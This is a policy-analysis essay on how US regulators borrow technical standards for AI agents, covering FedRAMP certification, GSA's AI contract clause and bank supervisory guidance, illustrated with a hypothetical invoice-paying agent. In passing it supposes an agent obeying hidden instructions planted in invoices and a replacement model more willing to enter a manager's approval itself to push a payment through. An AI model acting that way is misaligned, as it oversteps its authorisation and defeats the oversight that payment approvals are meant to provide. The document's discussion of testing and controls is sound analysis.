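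These state laws also support the case for sector regimes by deferring to them. Ohio accepts conformity with the security rules of federal health or financial privacy law in place of a listed framework. Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with TRAIGA's section on discrimination if it follows banking law. Colorado's new statute largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and generally deems insurers compliant if they are subject to the state's insurance law on algorithms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

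A standard can affect liability even without a safe harbour, because courts admit industry standards as evidence of what a reasonable firm would do. Fryc concludes that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements", which seems too strong. One decision Fryc quotes treats advisory guidelines as admissible but "not conclusive", and the cases cited on this point involve cars, tyres and a cruise line, among other things. In some of them, courts ruled against manufacturers that had met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger.

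### When non-binding guidance binds

A federal agency generally has to publish a binding rule in draft and consider comments before adopting it. It can issue guidance much more quickly, so it may be tempted to present a binding rule as guidance.

In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2000), electricity companies accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of using guidance to impose binding requirements. Under a 1992 EPA rule, states had to add periodic monitoring to a factory's or power station's pollution permit if the underlying emission standard lacked it. In 1998 the EPA issued guidance telling states to review existing monitoring too, and strengthen it where it was insufficient. The companies complained that state officials were now insisting on continuous smoke monitors where the standard called for a trained observer. The officials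 had good reason to follow the guidance because the EPA could block any permit they proposed.

The EPA pointed to a closing disclaimer that the document was "intended solely as guidance". The court dismissed this as boilerplate that the agency had been adding to all its guidance since 1991, and said the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a decree from a tsar. It held that guidance is binding "for all practical purposes" if, for example, an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it or leads people to believe that permits that don't follow it will be invalid. The EPA had in effect amended its rule without the required procedure, so the court set the guidance aside.

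Agencies have won later cases by leaving decision-makers a real choice. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), an environmental group challenged guidance on which pollution increases were small enough for states to treat as harmless. The D.C. Circuit declined to review the guidance because states were free to ignore it, and a state that used it still had to justify each permit with evidence. The court considered the guidance's actual legal effect, how the agency described it and whether the agency had applied it as binding. It also relied on *Hawkes*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision in which ignoring an agency's determination exposed landowners to serious penalties. Binding guidance is still hard to distinguish from non-binding guidance, and the D.C. Circuit (2019) conceded that "predictable answers have eluded courts and commentators".

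Suppose a bank regulator cites the Payment Agent Standard in guidance. If examiners accept the $50 cap and evening checks from a bank that can show they work, the guidance resembles the document in *Sierra Club*. If they criticise every bank whose agent can release payments, regardless of its evidence, and threaten enforcement, the guidance looks more like the document in *Appalachian Power*. The comparison is rough because both cases were about clean air, and the 2020 court stressed that the answer depends on the statutes involved.

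When regulators apply their guidance more strictly, firms find it harder to avoid the standard, but a court also becomes more likely to find that the guidance should have been issued as a rule. A court can only decide that if someone sues, and a bank may well prefer removing one permission from its agent to suing the authority that will examine it again next year.

### An alternative that almost nobody uses

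Some standards are optional in law, but nearly every firm follows them. Wide adoption alone doesn't show that firms have no real choice, since they may simply find the standards worth following.

For example, suppose a vendor can meet the Payment Agent Standard for $200,000 or prove its agent's safety with its own tests for $150,000. If the regulator treats both kinds of evidence equally, the vendor will run its own tests. But suppose the regulator approves conforming products immediately and has a 30% chance of initially rejecting the vendor's own evidence, and a rejection would cost the vendor $500,000 in delayed sales. The expected cost of using its own tests is now $150,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $300,000, so the vendor will follow the standard.

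The regulator's treatment has added $150,000 to the cost of the alternative, which is a reasonable measure of the standard's force. If meeting the standard cost only $100,000, the vendor would choose it under either policy, so counting conforming firms wouldn't show which policy was in force. Comparing approval times and rejection rates for firms that did and did not use the standard would be more informative. But if almost no firms try the alternative, there will be little data, and firms may avoid it because they overestimate the risk.

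So a borrowed standard can be voluntary in law even when firms find it hard to avoid, which is the concern of premise 5. Courts use a narrower test, looking for legal consequences such as penalties or lost permits, and a few months of delayed sales might not count.

### Which routes support premise 5

Incorporation by reference supports the premise most strongly, because a firm can avoid the standard only by changing its business or breaking the law. Procurement conditions are nearly as strong for suppliers that depend on the buyer, but have little effect on those that don't. Recognition supports the premise if other evidence is slow, expensive or risky to use, as in the vendor's case. Supervisory guidance can be just as hard to avoid, depending on how examiners behave and whether anyone challenges them.

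Safe harbours support the premise only weakly. Ohio's gives firms a reason to adopt a cybersecurity framework, but a firm without one can still defend itself in other ways. The Texas law gives firms little benefit for complying with NIST's profile, and Colorado withdrew its defence before any firm could use it. Private contracts can be strict, but their force comes from the customer's bargaining power and need not involve an authority. Contracts are more relevant to premise 6, because they can extend a bank's obligations to a software supplier that no bank regulator supervises.

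## Procurement conditions and the cloud precedent

Hundreds of cloud companies have paid assessors to check their products against SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. No law obliges a private software company to follow the catalogue, but US federal agencies generally may not use a cloud service without such a check. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the Obama administration created to support its 2011 "Cloud First" policy, organises these checks. According to ProPublica, agencies had previously vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. A company that sells an AI agent to the federal government as a cloud service now has to go through FedRAMP too.

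### How a cloud service gets cleared

The traditional route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. It has six steps:

1. **Baseline.** The vendor works out how much harm a breach of its service could do, which gives an impact level of low, moderate or high. The baselines for these levels contain 156, 323 and 410 controls.
2. **Security plan.** The vendor describes in writing how it meets each control.
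3. **Assessment.** An accredited outside firm, which the vendor chooses and pays, tests the controls and reports what it finds.
4. **Authorisation.** An official at a sponsoring agency reads the results, accepts the remaining risk and signs an Authorization to Operate. FedRAMP then does its own review and lists the service as authorised on its public Marketplace.
5. **Reuse.** Other agencies can rely on the same documents, though each still signs its own authorisation.
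6. **Continuing reports.** The vendor regularly reports new weaknesses and its progress in fixing old ones, and an assessor returns every year.

Suppose a vendor offers federal agencies accounting software that has no AI in it yet and is rated at the moderate impact level. NIST includes the least-privilege control, AC-6, in its moderate and high baselines but not in its low one, so the vendor must meet it. In its security plan, the vendor writes that support engineers can see error logs but not customers' invoices. The assessor samples some accounts and finds an engineer who can open every invoice. The vendor either removes the access or adds the problem to a list of outstanding weaknesses, with a deadline for fixing it. One department reads the assessor's report and authorizes the software, and a second department can do the same a few weeks later without repeating the tests.

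Now the vendor adds an invoice agent. AC-6 already covers software that acts for a user, so the assessor should include the agent's accounts in the sample. But the agent has two sets of permissions, and the assessor normally sees only the set inside the vendor's cloud, where they can check that the agent reaches only the right customer's data. The department grants the other set, which the agent uses to log in to the department's own mailbox, ledger and payment system. If one of those logins can release payments, it won't appear in the vendor's assessment, because it belongs to the department's system.

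FedRAMP's current rules for agencies address this only indirectly. Agencies must review the vendor's secure configuration guide, adjust the relevant settings, and authorise their own system in addition to relying on the vendor's certificate. Whether the invoice agent's most dangerous permission is configured safely therefore depends on the quality of the vendor's guide and whether anyone at the department follows it.

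A change of model is even harder to fit into this process. If the vendor replaced the agent's language model with one that behaves quite differently but left the agent's permissions unchanged, the agent would still pass AC-6. NIST's overlay for single agents, once drafted, might address this.

### What the 2026 rules change

FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a route called 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change*, published on 25 June 2026, opened 20x to cloud providers in general and launched the programme's Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both routes.

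FedRAMP 20x mainly changes the evidence vendors provide. A Rev5 vendor writes paragraphs about its controls, while a 20x vendor must report against Key Security Indicators, which describe security results that software can often check. For example, one indicator in the 2025 pilot called for least-privilege access for all accounts, including those that no person uses. *Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that vendors now largely define and justify their own security methods. *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes*, a guide by the hosting company GovDataHosting, says that 20x vendors can also get certified before they have a government customer, whereas Rev5 vendors needed a sponsoring agency to start.

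For the invoice agent, a vendor might run a nightly script that compares the agent's permissions in the vendor's cloud with an approved list and publishes the result in a machine-readable format. If an engineer widened the agent's access, agencies could know the next day instead of waiting for the annual assessment. This is an improvement, but the script would only detect departures from the list, so it would not flag overly broad access that the vendor had already approved.

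The rules also replace the three impact levels with four certification classes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new transitional class for vendors that plan to obtain a higher one. FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's Authorization to Operate.

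The changes arrive in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The rules for agencies take effect; vendors can adopt theirs early |
| 3 August 2026 | FedRAMP opens the 20x route for Class A |
| 31 August 2026 | FedRAMP opens the 20x route for Classes B and C |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for vendors too |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
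| End of 2028 | Expected end of Rev5 status |

FedRAMP gives existing Rev5 vendors a grace period until their first independent assessment after 1 January 2027, so they have a little longer than the table suggests. For 20x vendors, the annual assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator from that date, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

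The "No Additional Security Requirements" rule (FedRAMP, 2026) could make it harder for agencies to ask vendors about AI agents. It bars agencies from requiring "additional information or materials" from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP itself requires. An agency can make an exception if its head, or someone with delegated authority, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask general questions and seek clarification.

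The May 2026 draft in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) went further and barred additional "security requirements". The final version kept the heading but changed the text, so an agency can arguably still require a safer product, though it can't easily require proof that the product is safer.

Suppose a department wants to see how often the invoice agent obeys hidden instructions in test invoices. If FedRAMP doesn't require these results, the department's security team can demand them from the vendor only if the agency head or a delegate makes a formal determination. The rule spares vendors the situation before FedRAMP, when forty agencies could send the same vendor forty questionnaires. But it works best when the central list of requirements is complete, and for agents it isn't. *FedRAMP's 2026 Control Updates Are On The Horizon* (Litoborski, 2026) summarises four sets of proposed changes to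 the Rev5 controls, which affect nearly every family in SP 800-53. The changes it describes concern matters such as vulnerability scanning, staff vetting and login methods, and none is specific to AI.

The same rule would make any future FedRAMP requirement for agents very powerful. If FedRAMP added an indicator on testing for prompt injection, for example, every certified agent would have to meet it. Until FedRAMP adds such requirements, individual agencies will find it hard to impose their own.

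### Other conditions on buying AI

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI and deals largely with contract terms on who owns the data, whether the vendor may train on it, and how the agency can switch to another vendor. Both memoranda use a statutory definition of AI that mentions an "intelligent software agent", but neither sets separate technical requirements for agents.

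Agencies may also lack the staff to follow the memoranda. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called human oversight of AI "untenable" after workforce reductions.

In August 2025, FedRAMP moved some AI services to the front of the queue for its 20x pilot. It prioritized conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, not agents specifically. Google's Gemini for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT have both obtained pilot certifications. These products may since have gained the ability to take actions such as sending email, which changes what a certification needs to cover.

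The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP and negotiates many government-wide contracts, explicitly names agents in its new AI contract clause. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, chatbot, "agentic system" or similar product that handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies immediately and that GSA can later rescind or turn into a formal regulation.

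Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or worsens its performance. The government may run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. Vendors must also pass requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data.

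Suppose the vendor installs a new model that is more willing to enter a manager's approval to get a payment through. The vendor would have to report this weakening of a behavioural constraint, which AC-6 would not require. But it would first have to notice the change and judge it material. Wiley describes the clause as aimed at safeguarding government data, and the duty to report changes does not specify a test of how an agent behaves. The government's right to run its own tests could make up for this, if agencies have suitable tests and people to run them.

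The clause is only weak evidence that authorities borrow technical texts. GSA seems to have written most of it itself, although the definition of open-source components follows SP 800-53. GSA also had to bargain with suppliers over the wording. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and GSA dropped this in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections. GSA then exempted AI that contractors use only internally and narrowed subcontractors' duties.

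Not all of the government's conditions are about safety. GSA has mostly removed the "unbiased AI principles" that earlier drafts required vendors to follow, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the phrase could serve as a pretext for rejecting vendors. Buyers can set whatever procurement conditions they want, and a vendor that depends on the sale may have to accept them all.

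Defence contractors face a separate condition, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Defense Department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years, with outside assessments becoming more common from November 2026. A contractor that holds sensitive but unclassified information generally has to meet 110 requirements from SP 800-171, a NIST document derived largely from SP 800-53. The requirements include least privilege, but none is specific to AI agents. If the contractor stores such information in a cloud service, the service must meet FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent. A cloud vendor may therefore have to meet that standard even if all its customers are private companies.

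Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 could add requirements for AI. It directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework could build on CMMC. The risks listed in the section include data poisoning, tampering and theft, so it focuses more on attacks on AI systems than on what an agent might do unprompted. The Act leaves the choice of controls to the department.

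### Cost, waiting time and output

FedRAMP has long had a reputation for being slow and expensive. In January 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups, many of which would need several government customers to recover the cost.

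GSA has since reported more than 100 FedRAMP authorisations in fiscal year 2025, at least twice as many as in the year before, and said the wait for final review had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. The 20x route started slowly, with more than 17 months between its announcement and the first Class A certification, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*.

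By early November 2026, seven products had FedRAMP Class A certifications, twelve had pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14 had pilot certifications in Class C. The AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a Class C certification under the full new rules, less than two months after that route opened. The security firm 360 Advanced (2026) was its assessor. Nearly 100 other products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. In July, the compliance company Vanta obtained a 20x Class C certification for a product that *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) describes as an agentic platform.

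These numbers are good news for agencies that want newer software, but they don't measure how thorough the reviews are. When ProPublica reported on FedRAMP in March 2026, it had only about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. A small team can review more products by automating the work or by looking less closely, and the number of certificates rises either way. FedRAMP said on its blog that agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but that it couldn't yet properly demonstrate this.

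### Two failures in Microsoft's cloud

In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the hackers had obtained a signing key Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the forged tokens work for business and government accounts too.

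The board counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people, and found that the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium feature. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

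FedRAMP had authorised the government service that the hackers entered. SP 800-53 has controls on managing cryptographic keys, so the breach can't be blamed on a missing requirement. But the stolen key came from a consumer login system, which may well have been outside the part of Microsoft's cloud that FedRAMP's assessors examined. An assessment would likewise miss a weakness in the invoice agent's login to the department's payment system if it didn't cover that login.

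The other case concerns the review itself. Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorised it in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for review. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves through the service and where Microsoft encrypts it. ProPublica, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, reports that the reviewers never got diagrams with enough detail, even for email, the first service they asked about.

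Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, since they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. This is an odd arrangement for a system that relies on independent reports, and it suggests FedRAMP knew that having companies pay their own assessors was a problem.

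In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start again. Two months later, Justice officials joined Microsoft at a meeting and criticised FedRAMP's work. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and found fundamental problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

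FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, subject to continued oversight and with a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Agencies had been free to use the service during the review, and it had spread to other departments and to defence contractors such as Boeing.

Microsoft disputes much of this. In *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), the company calls the reporting flawed and says that the authorisation followed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". It describes repeated exchanges with reviewers as normal for such a large service, and the conditions attached to the authorisation as standard practice. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for how to draw the diagrams. He may have a point, though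 the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same level of detail. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said that FedRAMP had since strengthened its oversight, and that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest.

The replies don't really explain the internal summary. If the review had established that GCC High was secure, the team wouldn't have needed to mention the agencies already using it. But the summary doesn't show that GCC High was insecure either. FedRAMP's reviewers approved it without finding out whether it was secure.

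### The buyer's power before and after adoption

For most vendors, the procurement condition works as premise 5 predicts. A small company that wants federal customers has to meet requirements derived from SP 800-53, because agencies can easily do without its product. The condition does not always apply at the bidding stage. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that vendors can win a contract without an existing certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). But agencies still have to authorise the system before they use it.

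The government's position weakens as more agencies come to depend on a product. Suppose each department would have to spend $2 million to replace the invoice agent. FedRAMP's refusal to certify it would then cost $2 million if one department uses the agent, and $60 million if thirty do. The possible damage from a breach also grows with the number of users, so refusing may be just as sensible as before. But it is harder, because the departments would pay the replacement cost now and can hope that the breach never happens.

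Agents could make such dependence worse because, unlike an email service, they can replace the staff who do the work. A department that has let its invoice clerks go may have nobody to process invoices while its agent is suspended, which would make GSA's right to suspend a model at any time difficult to use.

Competition might help, because several companies sell capable models and agencies can switch between them more easily than between office software suites. The government has already shown some willingness to drop an AI supplier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" early in 2026. By October of that year, however, GSA was expanding its agreement with Anthropic, with a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

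It is also somewhat unclear who should reject a dangerous agent, since FedRAMP and the agencies can each reasonably think the other is responsible. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Agencies, however, often lack the staff for a thorough review, and under the 2026 rules they need high-level approval to demand more information than FedRAMP does.

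The 20x route removes one cause of the trouble with GCC High, because a vendor no longer needs a sponsoring agency that then has a stake in the outcome. But Class A gives vendors a new way to gain users before a full review. FedRAMP advises agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the vendor is actively seeking a higher class. That exception could apply for years, since Microsoft was actively seeking authorisation for GCC High for most of five years.

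## Supervisory guidance and the finance precedent

A federal department can refuse to buy an AI agent, but it can't tell a private company how to use one. Bank regulators come much closer to doing that, because their examiners inspect how a bank runs its business, including any agent it has built or bought. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. For 15 years these agencies relied on guidance that was not legally binding to shape how banks use mathematical models, so finance is a good test of whether guidance can be hard to avoid without being law.

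### What an examiner can ask for

Examiners have a legal right to see nearly all of a bank's records and systems and to question its staff. They examine most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine bank examinations by mid-2026, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), which cites Reuters. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has put on its AI systems, how people review the output, whether someone can shut a system down in an emergency, and who has the authority to do so. They also ask whether AI tools are using data without authorisation. So far, the agencies have mostly been gathering information and have not demanded specific practices.

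Suppose a bank uses the invoice agent to pay its own suppliers, and an examiner notices that the agent can release payments of any size. The examiner might just mention it to the bank's managers or record it as a "supervisory observation". The OCC and FDIC set a standard for these observations in August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). A more serious step is a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), a written finding that the bank has to correct.

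A bank that leaves an MRA uncorrected risks a lower supervisory rating, which can block acquisitions and raise its deposit insurance premiums. The MRA itself is not a court order and carries no fine, but the regulator can escalate to a formal enforcement action. In 2020, for example, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and data governance, and required it to get the OCC's agreement before any significant acquisition. In 2024 it fined the bank another $75 million for fixing the problems too slowly.

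### Why banks follow texts that bind nobody

Under the OCC's own regulation, examiners cannot issue an MRA for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. An examiner can therefore write that the invoice agent's unlimited power to release payments is unsafe, and point to the guidance to show a safer arrangement, but can't write that the agent violates the guidance.

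Following the guidance usually makes an examination easier for a bank. The examiners know the text, and the bank can show them documents in the form they expect. A bank with its own approach has to explain it from the beginning, to examiners who will return the next year. It also can't easily find out whether examiners accepted a similar approach at a competitor, because examination findings are confidential.

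The same confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to measure how closely banks comply, but a speech by the OCC (2024) includes some of the few public figures. In August 2024, about 4% of all the institutions the OCC supervised had an adverse rating for information technology, compared with 33% of large banks. Large banks have plenty of compliance staff and surely know the guidance well, so knowing what examiners want doesn't guarantee that a bank will do it.

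### Model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for a borrower's chance of defaulting. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that badly underestimated how many investments could fail together.

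The Federal Reserve divided good practice into three parts: development and use, validation, and governance. For the default formula, the developers would document their data and assumptions and test the results. Independent validators would then look for mistakes and compare the predictions with what borrowers did. Governance meant setting policies, keeping a list of the bank's models, and making someone responsible for each. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed.

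SR 11-7 was influential enough to cause a dispute over its legal status. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the Federal Reserve should have submitted it to Congress. GAO accepted that the guidance was non-binding but explained that the Act covers such documents too. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, therefore goes too far in taking the decision to mean that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". GAO's more useful finding is that SR 11-7 had a "substantial impact" on banks, because it could lead them to change their internal operations.

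On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and gentler text, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The old guidance said that all banks "should ensure" their policies were consistent with it. The new one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mostly describes "sound practice", and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC, when it adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, generally exempted only banks with under $1 billion. The new guidance retains effective challenge and validation before a model's first use, though a bank with an urgent need may now use a model before validating it if it takes extra care.

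In a footnote, the agencies excluded AI agents from the guidance on the grounds that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore still covers a statistical model that predicts which suppliers will deliver late, but not an AI agent that pays suppliers.

This makes some sense. A validator can check a loan default model by comparing a predicted default rate of 3% with the actual rate a year later. An agent that chooses its own steps produces no single number to compare, so much of the old method doesn't apply. The American Banker piece accepts this but argues that the agencies should not have removed a framework without replacing it.

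Agents are still subject to supervision. Under the same footnote, each bank chooses suitable controls for them as part of its general risk management, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that agents remain subject to the same general expectations as a bank's other activities.

### What banks did with the gap

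Banks kept deploying agents while they waited for guidance. Tolomia reports that many were running pilots, and that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention.

The American Banker piece reports that most institutions had set up an AI committee, banned unapproved tools and listed approved ones. It considers these steps necessary but insufficient, and possibly harmful if they make a bank feel safer than it is. For example, the list would show an examiner that the bank had approved the invoice agent, but not whether the agent's login can release payments or whether anyone checks. Under SR 11-7 each model had an owner and an independent validator, but a bank that runs several agents in a chain may not have decided who is responsible for a mistake that one agent passes to the next.

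Bankers had mixed feelings about the lack of rules. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had warned the White House's science office about barriers caused by "a lack of regulatory clarity". But the American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it left room for innovation, even though it added little clarity on agents.

The regulators also seemed to regard the gap as temporary. In its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a joint request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) was telling banks to expect more guidance. In the meantime, examiners stretched the existing guidance on models, vendors and consumer protection to cover agents.

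### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled much of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. This guide for examiners explains how to evaluate banks' use of AI and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The guide has sixteen components, grouped into six "pillars". Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The questions in the last column are examples for the invoice agent, not the OCC's own.

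| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent release payments, or only prepare them? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could a wrong payment cost, and could the bank get it back? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves a change to a supplier's bank details? |
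| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who would notice if the agent's error rate doubled? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would suppliers get paid if the bank had to switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the payment limit works? |

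The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests sorting AI uses into risk tiers based on those consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much the bank lets the system act for it) and the degree of human oversight. The technology's sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

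A bank might use a basic program that automatically pays any invoice under $10,000 that matches a purchase order. A fraudster who learns the rule could send many fake invoices for $9,900. The bank might also use a powerful language model to draft replies to suppliers, which a clerk edits and sends. If a draft is wrong, the clerk loses a few minutes correcting it. But if the bank later lets the model send its own replies and act on the answers, the risk rises sharply even though the technology hasn't changed.

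The April guidance excludes simple rule-based software as well as agents. The payment program in the example is both, so the guidance would not have covered it. This is odd, because the program is the more dangerous of the two systems.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that can affect the classification, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions. An agent that makes instant payments might therefore belong in a higher tier than one whose payments are held overnight and can still be cancelled.

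Several components resemble the standards for agents described earlier. Under cybersecurity, examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the "attack surface", the set of points an attacker could exploit. Least privilege rests on similar reasoning. On human controls, the OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the agent and can step in. The resilience component also covers outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's shopping agent. NIST's identity project leaves these agents out for now.

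The most debatable choice is to have examiners not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the loss counts as operational risk, as a clerk's mistake would. This spares banks a second bureaucracy for AI, but broad categories can hide differences that turn out to matter. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of regulators before the financial crisis, who treated all AAA-rated securities as similarly safe, though some were far more fragile.

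Agents could cause a similar problem if many of them depend on the same language model. Fifty departments might each rate their own agent as low risk without anyone assessing the combined effect of the model failing in all of them at once. In April the agencies called it sound practice to assess the combined risk of conventional models, including their shared assumptions. For AI, the OCC says there is no requirement to aggregate the risk, although its reporting component mentions concentrations.

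### Can banks ignore the framework?

The OCC describes its framework as a resource for examiners that creates no new expectations, and it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Schroeder (2026) observed in a Reuters report published the same day, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that "banks typically comply closely with such guidance".

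Both statements can be true, because the OCC is describing the document's legal status and Reuters is describing how banks behave. A bank that knows what examiners will be reading has a strong reason to read it too. Within ten days, Morrison Foerster had repeated the OCC's disclaimer to clients and summarised the considerations that examiners may apply.

However, the Reuters observation rests on past experience, and the consequences of ignoring guidance have just become milder. Two days before the framework came out, a joint OCC and FDIC rule took effect that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets uniform standards for MRAs. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice generally has to be both imprudent and likely either to materially harm the bank's financial condition or to create a material risk of loss to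 the deposit insurance fund. When the OCC (2026) announced the rule, Comptroller Jonathan Gould told examiners to put material financial risks above concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

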